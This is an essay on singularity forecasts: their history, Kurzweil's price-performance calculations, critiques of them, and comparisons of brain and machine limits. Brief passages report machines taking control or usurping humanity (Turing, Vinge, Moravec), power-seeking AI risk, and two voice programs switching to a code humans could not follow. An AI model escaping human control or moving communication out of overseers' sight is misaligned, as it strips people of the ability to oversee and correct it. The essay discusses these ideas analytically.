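# Will machine intelligence exceed human cognitive limits and reshape the natural world?

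## What is claimed, and where the idea came from

The idea that machines will one day think better than people, and will then take charge of much of the physical world, is about as old as the electronic computer. Its supporters argue that human thought is limited by the brain, which has to fit inside a skull, runs on slow cells and wears out within a century or so. Because machines do not have these limits, supporters think machine intelligence can grow past ours, take over invention, and in time direct natural processes on the scale of a planet or more. The best-known advocate is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has defended the idea in books since the 1990s. Many writers call the turning point the *singularity*, though they disagree on what the word means.

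### Four claims

The argument contains four claims, which supporters and critics often fail to separate. The first, *possibility*, is that the limits of the human brain are not limits on all intelligence, and that a mind far more capable than any human one could exist in silicon or some other material. The second, *overtaking*, is that machines will pass human limits. The third, the *date*, is that they will do so by a stated year. The fourth, *power over nature*, is that the resulting intelligence will direct natural processes on a large scale, for instance by managing a planet's climate or turning ordinary matter into computing hardware.

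Anyone who predicts when machines will overtake human intelligence must also believe that they will, and anyone who believes they will must believe it is possible. But someone can think it is possible without expecting it to happen, or expect it without giving a date. Power over nature also requires more than superior intelligence, since a machine could out-think every physicist alive and still lack the energy, the factories or the permission to move much matter.

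Someone can accept that an artificial mind greater than ours is possible and still reject the other claims. In 1992, Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reports that the participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates (a *substrate* is the physical material in which a mind or a computation runs), but disagreed about how much computing a brain does. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the machines of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. An engineer who shared that suspicion, and who also thought that chip makers would run out of improvements long before they closed such a gap, could accept the possibility of a greater artificial mind without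 expecting anyone to build one. She would therefore have no date to offer and would not expect machines to control the weather.

Muehlhauser (2012) divides the subject differently. He surveys the case for an "intelligence explosion" and defends a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, which combines the claim about overtaking with a date. He then argues separately that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow. He begins the paper by listing what he is not claiming, because readers associate "singularity" with many different positions.

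### Terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Authors disagree about whether it must match an ordinary adult or an expert in each field, and about how many tasks it may fail. A statement that AGI has arrived therefore means little without a definition. Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, a survey of how technology leaders use these words, reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that he believed AGI had effectively arrived.

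The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a harder test than AGI because machines have to outperform people, not just match them, and do so at lower cost. A system that equalled every professional but cost ten times as much to run could qualify as AGI but would not be HLMI. The surveys also ask about *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

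*Superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book of that name, distinguishes three forms of it, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it.
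- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing system. It improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it suits work that divides into parallel parts.
- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, however long they take. The usual comparison is with the gap between humans and other animals.

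The guide illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with an internet search. A person sped up tenfold finds a fact in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would. Quality is harder to measure, because nobody knows what ten times the quality would mean. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually produce the others, so they differ more in what they can do directly than in what they can ultimately reach.

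Vinge had made a similar distinction two decades earlier. He called fast thinking alone "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind that does more than run faster. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without having a single human insight.

In its loosest common sense, a *singularity* is a point at which machine intelligence drives change too fast for people to follow. The writers who made the word famous each meant something narrower.

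### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Alan Turing expressed the idea in 1951, before it had a name. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes him as saying that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He expected machines to take control at some stage.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann. In the obituary *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958), a friend of 25 years, recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. These gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as before. Ulam's record of the conversation is only one sentence long and does not make clear which of the two men chose the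 phrase. The surrounding passage concerns von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science. Von Neumann's 1955 essay, *Can we survive technology*, attributes the crisis to technological progress outgrowing an environment both "undersized and underorganized". Both texts describe people being outpaced by their inventions as a whole, not by intelligent machines.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind.

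Good had little interest in machines that merely equal people. A speaker on British television had remarked that there was no point in building one, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century, most likely with a very large artificial neural network. Using an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, he valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but added that the value might be negative because humanity might become redundant. He said very little about nature, but he expected the machine to transform society in ways nobody could imagine.

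The roboticist Hans Moravec recast the relation between people and machines as one of parent and child. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years. His earlier estimates had assumed multimillion-dollar computers, but he explained in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998) that for *Mind Children* he had recalculated, this time expecting humanlike performance from personal computers costing ten thousand dollars. He expected machines to succeed humans as well as surpass them. In a passage on organism.earth's page of quotations from Moravec, he describes a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", though he does not present this as oblivion. He also expected the machines to move out into space, so his forecast includes power over nature.

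Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its modern sense in a paper for a 1993 NASA symposium. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

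Vinge credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway, but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. Good had written that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. He also thought von Neumann had been describing normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Vinge emphasized the limits of prediction. He described the singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded", and noted that science-fiction writers had already encountered it as an opaque wall across the future they were trying to describe. Beyond that point he offered only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind among the other animals.

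Kurzweil adopted Vinge's term "singularity" but changed its meaning. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) introduced his law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress grows exponentially because each stage supplies tools for the next. In the same book he predicted that by 2099 no clear distinction between people and computers would remain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029 and the singularity by 2045, the two dates most often quoted from him. He kept both in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), subtitled *When We Merge with AI*. He describes the merger as happening in steps, starting with people's existing reliance on external devices for memory and calculation. Later, he expects microscopic machines in the brain to connect it to computers, and the nonbiological share of each person's thinking to grow until it far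 exceeds the biological share. After that, he expects intelligence to spread outward from Earth and reorganise the matter it reaches.

Kurzweil differs from Good in expecting people to merge with the machines as much as to be overtaken by them. Good's intelligence explosion begins at a threshold, when a machine becomes a better designer than people are, and people are then at best its supervisors. Kurzweil needs no threshold, because his curve is already rising and continues through the human level, and people advance with it. Vinge also took the joining of people and computers seriously and thought it might well be the easier route, but Kurzweil makes dated forecasts past the point where Vinge thought forecasting had to stop. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2007 that these meanings of "singularity" do not support one another, because a smooth extrapolation fits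 poorly with both a sudden explosion and a future that nobody can predict.

### Who holds which claim now

Kurzweil asserts all four claims. Bostrom is confident that machine intelligence can exceed human limits. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes his view as being that we do not know how intelligent a biological or a synthetic mind can be, but we can be sure that synthetic minds can go much further. He is more reserved about timing. When asked in July 2026 whether the singularity had begun, he compared it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller may not notice the crossing, and said that current systems show only the "first stirrings" of self-improvement.

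Shivam collects statements from several heads of AI companies who now say the singularity is near or already under way. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity". In July Elon Musk wrote that we are in it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said the same on a podcast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun that year. They do not all mean Good's intelligence explosion. In a June 2025 essay, Altman described a "larval version" of self-improvement and distinguished it from an AI system that rewrites its own code with no human involved.

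The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy deny that the threshold has been reached. Russell also doubted that Altman believed it, since Altman had recently said that AI might do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Both men have warned for years about machines more capable than people, so they dispute only the date. Others have challenged the possibility itself. Vinge credited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle with widely respected arguments against machine sapience, although Searle's argument concerned understanding and leaves room for a machine that outperforms people without understanding anything.

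The statements of 2026 are about the pace of AI development and mostly don't cover power over nature. One reply, from the economist Ajay Agrawal, does touch on it. He said that AI systems "do not want anything" and that any purpose they display comes from the people who set their objectives. If he is right, machines might one day be able to direct natural processes on a large scale, but people would still decide what those processes were directed toward.

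## Kurzweil's argument from exponential growth

Kurzweil supports his two dates, 2029 for human-level machine intelligence and 2045 for the singularity, with a general claim about technology, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, and a calculation about computer hardware. The calculation extends the line on a chart of *price-performance*, the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, until it reaches an estimate of what human brains can do. He first studied such trends as an inventor. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he explains that most inventors fail because of bad timing, not because their devices don't work, so he wanted to predict when the conditions for an invention would be right.

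### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage likewise feeds into the next. Computers are his main example. He points out in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but now use computers that work out many details of the next generation's design.

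A quantity that grows exponentially increases by a constant factor in each period, for instance by doubling every year. Kurzweil argues that the doubling time itself shortens, because people put more money into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. He calls the result "double" exponential growth. As evidence, he plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He used a scale on which steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and the points curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

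In Kurzweil's account, each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as engineers exhaust the method. Exponential growth continues overall because a new method, which he calls a paradigm, replaces the old one. He counts five in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he traces a smooth progression back to the machines that processed the 1890 American census. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because a trend that has already continued through four changes of technology may well continue through another. Kurzweil was comfortable predicting in 2001 that Moore's law would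 end by 2019.

He also applies the law to technical progress as a whole, which he believed was doubling in speed every decade. From this he calculated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2001. He counted the first decade as ten years at twice the starting rate, the second as ten years at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rose smoothly instead of jumping each decade, the total would be nearer 15,000. A larger problem is that progress in general has no unit, so nobody can check whether it has doubled. Both of his dates depend on computation per dollar, which does have a unit.

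Some critics think Kurzweil chooses examples that fit his argument. A commenter on *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* complained that he illustrates exponential growth in solar power with installed capacity instead of watts per dollar. He has since cited price as well, saying in Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024) that solar cells had become 99.7% cheaper since 1975. That is an exponential fall, but the price halved only about once every six years, several times more slowly than the price of computation. So even where the law holds, no one can use it to predict a date without measuring the doubling time for the technology in question.

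*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, presents the law as a supposed proof that the singularity is inevitable. It traces the word "singularity" to the mathematical term for a point where a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil notes that exponential growth always stays finite, and calls the word a metaphor for a change too large for people to comprehend at their present level of intelligence.

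### How he arrives at 2029

The first step is to estimate how much computation a brain does. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) scaled up from small regions that researchers had already simulated. A University of Texas simulation of part of the cerebellum used about 10⁸ calculations per second for 10⁴ neurons, or 10⁴ per neuron. Multiplying by the brain's 10¹¹ neurons gives 10¹⁵ calculations per second. Similar reasoning from the eye and the auditory system gave him about 10¹⁴. To be cautious, he rounded up to 10¹⁶ for a machine that does what a brain does. He thought a copy of a particular person's mind might need 10¹⁹.

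He then estimated when an ordinary buyer could afford that much computing power. A personal computer in 2005 performed more than 10⁹ calculations per second, and his chart showed $1,000 buying 10¹⁶ by 2025. He brought the date forward to "around 2020" by assuming that specialised chips could do repetitive work at a thousandth of the cost of general-purpose ones, and that networks could use the internet's idle computing power, which he put at 99% or more of the total.

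Machine intelligence needs software as well as hardware, and Kurzweil allowed about a decade after 2020 for the software. He expected it to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Better scanners would reveal how each region works, researchers would turn the data into working models, and engineers would build machines on the same principles. He expected that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse by text so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person.

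Because the growth is exponential, the date depends much less on the estimate of the brain's computing power than on the doubling time. If the true figure were a hundred times higher, the hardware would need fewer than seven more doublings, a delay of less than seven years at one doubling a year. Kling describes an objection by the researcher Ilkka Tuomi, who found that data on computing tend to show a doubling time closer to three years than to the eighteen months usually quoted. Over forty years, doubling every year multiplies computing power by about a trillion, while doubling every three years multiplies it by about ten thousand.

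### How he arrives at 2045

For the singularity, Kurzweil compares the computing power of all human brains with that of the hardware the world buys in a year. He counts ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each, for a total of 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expected yearly spending on hardware to reach $10¹² by 2030, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000 each.

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
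|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ | 10²⁶ |
| Lots of $1,000 in a year's spending | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| Calculations per second added in a year | 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ | 10³⁵ |
| All human brains | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Machines as a multiple of brains | 1 to 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The higher figures for the early 2030s assume that the two shortcuts work. In the book, $1,000 buys computing power equal to that of all human brains combined, and the hardware produced in a whole year is a billion times more powerful than humanity. Some summaries mistakenly apply the billionfold figure to a single $1,000 computer in 2045.

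AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs this argument and finds several gaps in it. Kurzweil compares a year's new hardware with all living brains when he should have counted all the hardware in use, though this hardly matters if computers last only a few years. He says that matching all human brains in the early 2030s will not be profound enough to count as the singularity, but he doesn't explain why the threshold should be a billion times that level rather than a thousand or a million. AI Impacts suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened. On that reading, 2045 is the latest date he can imagine for the singularity, not a prediction of when a particular event will occur.

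In a June 2024 *Science Friday* interview, Kurzweil said he was keeping his 2045 date for the singularity and saw no reason to change his 2029 date for human-level AI, although it would probably arrive sooner. But the singularity he now describes differs from the one he calculated in 2005. In his 2024 book, he defines it as the merger of people with machines, which he expects to extend human minds "many millions-fold". More hardware alone would not bring about this merger, because it also requires a device that can link a brain to a computer in enough detail.

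### What $1,000 has bought

Kurzweil reports in his 2024 book that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation. He told Science Friday that the best machines had gone from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 to 135 billion. He described this as a 75-quadrillionfold increase, but his two figures differ by a factor of about 19 quadrillion, close to the 20 quadrillion given in The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*.

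In 2023, a dollar bought 135 billion calculations per second, so $1,000 bought about 1.35 × 10¹⁴. Kurzweil had expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶, roughly seventy times as much, by 2020 with the shortcuts or by 2025 without them.

The comparison also depends on how precise each calculation has to be, which Kurzweil did not specify in the interview. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 3080, a graphics card released in September 2020 at $699, performs about 3 × 10¹³ calculations per second on 32-bit numbers, so $1,000 bought about 4 × 10¹³. Using 16-bit numbers raises this about fourfold. The RTX 5080, launched in January 2025 at $999, performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ at 32 bits, only a third more per dollar. Nvidia advertises 1.8 × 10¹⁵ for the same card, but that figure counts 4-bit calculations and assumes the chip can skip many of them because they involve zeros. Much of the recent improvement has therefore come from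 lowering precision. Such gains are reasonable to count, since neural networks tolerate low precision well, but a chart that mixes precisions will show faster growth than one that holds precision fixed. Kurzweil's figure for 2023 is high enough that it probably includes some lower-precision calculations.

He has also lowered his estimate of the brain's computing speed, from 10¹⁶ calculations per second to 10¹⁴ in the 2024 book. By the new estimate, $1,000 bought enough computing power by 2023, three years later than he had predicted. He did not invent the lower figure to save his prediction, since it is at the bottom of the range he had calculated in 2005 before rounding up. He gave Science Friday a still lower figure, saying that human level needed "about a trillion" calculations per second. But he had just been speaking of calculations per dollar, and if he meant a trillion per dollar,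 $1,000 would buy 10¹⁵, which is between his two published estimates.

Kurzweil's 2045 date is harder to defend than his 2029 date because it requires growth to speed up. Price-performance would have to double about every seven months to go from 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2025 to 10²⁶ in 2045. In his 2024 book he gives the doubling time as about sixteen months, which matches the 11,200-fold improvement since 2005 and is longer than the one year he reported in 2001. In 2001 he also emphasised that the trend curved upward on a logarithmic graph, but he later told Science Friday that it is "an absolutely straight line". He still predicts 2045, although that date depended on the double exponential growth he no longer describes.

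If price-performance keeps doubling every sixteen months from the 2023 figure, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second in about 2031 and 10²⁶ in the mid-2070s. In 2045 a trillion dollars of hardware would add roughly 125 times the capacity of all human brains by Kurzweil's 2005 estimate of the brain's capacity, or about 12,500 times by his 2024 estimate. He never explained why the threshold should be a billion times, so he could still argue that the singularity will come in 2045, but his published calculation no longer leads to that date.

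### Where the software came from

Kurzweil expected brain scanning to supply the software. In the 2005 book he wrote that the resolution of non-invasive scanners was doubling about every year, but that scanning from inside the brain would work best. He predicted that by the 2020s engineers would be able to build nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell, and send billions of them through the brain's capillaries to record its neurons from close up. The walls of the brain's blood vessels block most substances, and a robot small enough to slip through would be too small to do much, so he proposed that the nanobot stay in the bloodstream and reach through the wall with an arm less than twenty nanometres wide.

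Nobody has built such a machine, and in the 2024 book Kurzweil places maturing nanotechnology in the 2030s. The progress in AI since 2005 came mainly from training large neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. It starts with random connections, and training adjusts their strengths until it gives the right answers. Kurzweil now attributes the progress to networks with many layers, which became practical in the mid-2010s when computing power and training examples were cheap enough. By his figures, a dollar bought about 2.8 billion times as much computation in 2016 as in 1969, when a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on the limits of single-layer networks discouraged research on them.

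The brain inspired the first neural networks, but the recent ones did not come from scanning it. Kurzweil himself observed in 2005 that real neurons could not learn by backpropagation, the standard way of training a network, because mammalian brains do not appear to have the backward connections it requires.

This supports his conclusion but weakens his argument for it. He was right that cheap computation would matter more than most researchers believed, and it made up for engineers' lack of the detailed knowledge of the brain that he thought they would need. But he allowed ten years for software because he estimated that understanding the brain would take that long. AI Impacts had already noted that he argued only that this understanding was growing fast, without comparing its pace with that of hardware or measuring it in years. If machines do reach human level by 2029, they will have done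 so by a different route, and he never estimated how long that route would take.

### Does the curve keep rising?

The simplest objection is that exponential growth always stops. Kurzweil himself mentions the rabbits of Australia, which multiplied until the land could support no more. The forecaster Theodore Modis argues that real growth processes follow a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then flattens out below a ceiling. Early on, the two curves are almost impossible to tell apart. At 1% of its ceiling, a logistic process is only 1% below the exponential it seemed to follow, and at 10% it is 10% below. Measurements of computers are not accurate enough to detect such gaps. Kurzweil calls the point where growth turns sharply upward the "knee" of the curve, and Modis replies that a logistic process can grow only about another 100-fold from there.

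Kurzweil agrees that each technology flattens out, but argues that another then takes over. He also accepts that physics sets a final limit, though he thinks it is very far away. Drawing on work by the physicist Seth Lloyd, he calculates that a kilogram of matter could perform about 10⁴² calculations per second without producing much heat, and up to 10⁵⁰ in the extreme case. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks computing is close to its final physical limit, but it doesn't show that a new paradigm will arrive on time. In 2005 he expected the sixth paradigm to be three-dimensional molecular computing, probably with carbon nanotubes. Twenty years later, the industry still relies on integrated circuits, which have lasted longer than he predicted but haven't improved as fast as his argument requires.

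Another problem is that an exponential curve has no knee, or point where it starts to steepen sharply. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that society entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve" in the early 2020s. If something doubles every year, its graph for any ten years looks exactly like its graph for any other ten once the vertical axis is rescaled. The curve appears to bend near the end of the graph because of where the person drawing it chose to stop, which is usually the present.

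The writer Kevin Kelly made a similar point in 2006 about another of Kurzweil's charts. The chart plots major events in the history of life and technology, from the first cells to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The events form a straight line that slopes down toward the present, as though the gaps between them were shrinking to nothing.

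People who remember recent events in more detail than distant ones would get such a line even if the pace of events had never changed. Suppose a historian lists one milestone for each tenfold step back in time: 100 years ago, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million. The gaps between them are 900 years, then 9,000, 90,000 and 900,000. Each gap is proportional to the age of the event that began it, so the historian's selection alone produces a straight line on logarithmic axes. A chronicler in the year 1000 who chose events the same way would have drawn the same line, ending in that year. Kelly concluded that the singularity on this chart is always near, since the line always ends "now".

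Kurzweil expected the complaint that he had picked the events himself, so he plotted fifteen lists from other sources, including encyclopaedias and museums. Modis had gathered much of this data. Using these lists answers the charge of personal bias but not Kelly's objection, because all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same moment and had more to say about recent times. The price-performance chart avoids this problem, since a computer's speed and price don't depend on what people remember.

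### Data, insight and the complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that Kurzweil was wrong about scientific progress, not hardware. They wrote that human-level software would require a deep understanding of how the mind works, and that scientific understanding does not grow exponentially. As researchers study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, an effect Allen and Greaves called the "complexity brake". They added that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and that trends of this kind can stop.

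Kurzweil replied the same month that most scientific laws describe the combined effect of many small events. No one can predict the path of a single gas molecule, but we can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the gas. He also argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because its design has to fit inside the human genome, which holds only about 50 million bytes of information after compression. The first argument shows only that a law of accelerating returns could exist. The second fails because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to analyse, and the instructions for the brain work only inside a living cell that is itself complicated.

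Kurzweil could give Allen and Greaves a better reply today by pointing to neural networks. The programs that train these networks are short, and many of the networks work very well even though researchers understand little about how they produce their answers. Allen and Greaves assumed that engineers have to understand intelligence before they can build it. If training can produce capable systems without such understanding, the complexity brake slows neuroscience more than it slows AI. The brake could still slow AI later if further progress requires a theory that nobody has.

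The neuroscientist David Linden made a closely related criticism, that Kurzweil was "conflating biological data collection with biological insight". Linden accepted that the data might be growing exponentially but thought insight was growing only linearly. He gave the example of genetics, where sequencing had become far faster and cheaper but knowledge of what genes do had advanced slowly. He also thought the spaces between brain cells were too narrow for nanobots to move through. He had no doubt that people would one day fully understand the brain, and disputed only Kurzweil's timetable.

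In the 2005 book, Kurzweil answered that working models follow closely behind the data. He still uses the kind of evidence that Linden objected to. In the 2024 book, he reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome had fallen by about 99.997% since 2005, which shows progress in collecting data. His better example, from the Science Friday interview, is AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. People had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins, and the system predicted 200 million. These predictions are useful and were produced very quickly, but knowing a protein's shape does not explain what the protein does. Linden has been right about the brain so far, since the scanning programme that Kurzweil expected in the 2020s has not taken place.

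### Would cheap computation change everything else?

The Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and asked what would follow if Kurzweil were right about hardware. He reposted the review in 2012 as *Singularity review repost* (John Q, 2012) and in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), and saw little need to change it either time. The 2026 version has a new subtitle comparing superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always twenty years away. Quiggin reissued the review because he thought it had anticipated the current debate about AI and economic growth.

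Quiggin accepted that computing power might grow a thousandfold in twenty years, and saw two possible results. Computers might do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost. They would then shrink as a share of the economy, and growth would depend on everything else, such as transport, haircuts and restaurant meals, where productivity had barely improved for decades. Alternatively, digital methods might spread from one industry to the next, as they had in communications and photography, and each industry would begin to grow as fast as computing. He wrote that a few years of 70% annual growth would make most current economic calculations irrelevant.

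Which of these happens depends on the *elasticity* of demand for computation, which is the percentage by which people buy more of it when its price falls by 1%. If they buy more than 1% extra, total spending on computation rises as it gets cheaper, and computing makes up a growing share of the economy. If they buy less than 1% extra, its share shrinks. The economy would keep growing at its usual rate of about 3% only if the elasticity were very close to one. In 2005 Quiggin thought it was slightly above one.

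A commenter on the 2012 post, JW Mason, doubted that anyone had measured this elasticity correctly. When a computer is twice as fast, statisticians count it as two computers. If speed doubles while people spend the same amount, the measured price halves and the measured quantity doubles, so the elasticity comes out at one whatever people want. Mason found that the value of all the computers in the United States rose only 3% between 2001 and 2011, while the official quantity index rose 133%. He concluded that computers were becoming a free good and that the singularity was not coming. His data end before the AI boom, so they cannot show which of Quiggin's two cases applies now.

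Quiggin also suggested a reason why the elasticity might stay near one. In some problems, such as weather forecasting, each equal step of improvement requires several times as much computation as the last. If each step needs twice as much, and computing power doubles every sixteen months, forecasters gain one step every sixteen months, so exponential growth in hardware produces linear progress. We can't tell from Kurzweil's chart which problems are like this, because it measures computing power rather than the benefit people get from it.

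Quiggin was unconvinced that the singularity was near and thought it was still best considered science fiction. But he did not rule out that information technology would spread through large parts of the economy and bring unprecedented growth. He argued that even a small probability of this would be worth planning for.

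## The argument that the brain's limits do not bind machines

Several writers argue, without relying on a growth curve, that machines can surpass human intelligence. They reason that evolution set the brain's size, speed and energy supply under pressures that had little to do with how well a mind could work, and that engineers don't have to keep to those limits. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, writes that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". He points out that ability varies among people and between species, and that machines already match or beat people at tasks such as calculation and game-playing. Bostrom and Moravec compare brains and machines in the same way. The argument supports only the claim that machines could surpass human intelligence.

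### The constraints one by one

The brain's figures in the table below are from Carlsmith, who takes the machine's two speeds from chapter 3 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The machine's power figure is for Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as of 2022.

| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling rate | At most some hundreds of firings a second per neuron | 2 billion clock cycles a second |
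| Signal speed | At most some hundreds of metres a second | 300 million metres a second, using light |
| Size | 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between them), inside a skull | A warehouse or larger |
| Power | About 20 watts | About 21 million watts |

In the first row, the machine has an advantage of about ten million to one. This doesn't mean that a computer thinks ten million times faster, because a clock cycle is one small step in a calculation, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, and billions of neurons work at once.

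Signal speed matters mainly because it limits size. A fast nerve signal, at 100 metres a second, crosses a brain 15 centimetres wide in 1.5 milliseconds. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine could be hundreds of kilometres across and still pass signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does. Brains can't easily speed up their wiring. Xie and Alanwar (2026) report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that the volume and energy use of nerve fibres rise with the square of the transmission rate, and that communication between neurons in the human cortex already uses 35 times as much energy as computation.

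Machines eventually face a similar problem. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, notes that the speed of light limits how quickly a spread-out system can respond as a single agent. A signal takes about 85 milliseconds to travel the Earth's diameter and back. A planet-sized machine that needed signals from all its parts before acting would therefore react about as slowly as a person, whose response time Takahashi puts at roughly 100 milliseconds.

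*Artificial Stupidity* cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can hold only about seven items in working memory. An ordinary laptop holds billions of numbers. The two counts are not directly comparable, however, because a person's "item" can be large. A chess master, for example, remembers a whole formation of pieces as one item.

The length of a human life also limits how much a person can learn. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, puts the maximum at well under a million hours of experience. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) calculates that someone who read two books a week for 70 years would finish 7,280. The highest claim it found came from the British prime minister William Gladstone, who said he had read 22,000. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 on more than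 400 billion *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Griffiths calculates that a person would have to speak nonstop for over 5,000 years to say that much.

Speech is also slow. Xie and Alanwar cite a study of 17 languages which found that speakers conveyed about 39 bits of information a second however fast they talked, because faster languages carry less information per syllable. A common data-centre network link carries 100 billion bits a second. Xie and Alanwar also describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice programs began talking in English, confirmed that they were both machines, and switched to a code of modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow.

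### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that thought is not much faster than speech. They measure behaviour in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second.

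Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks in which slow fingers could not explain the low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One recent record-holder studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 17.7 bits a second. The highest rates they list are 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so "10 bits" is a round number for a range from about 5 to 50. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016), a separate laboratory study, found that the processes that select what reaches consciousness handle only 3 to 4 bits a second.

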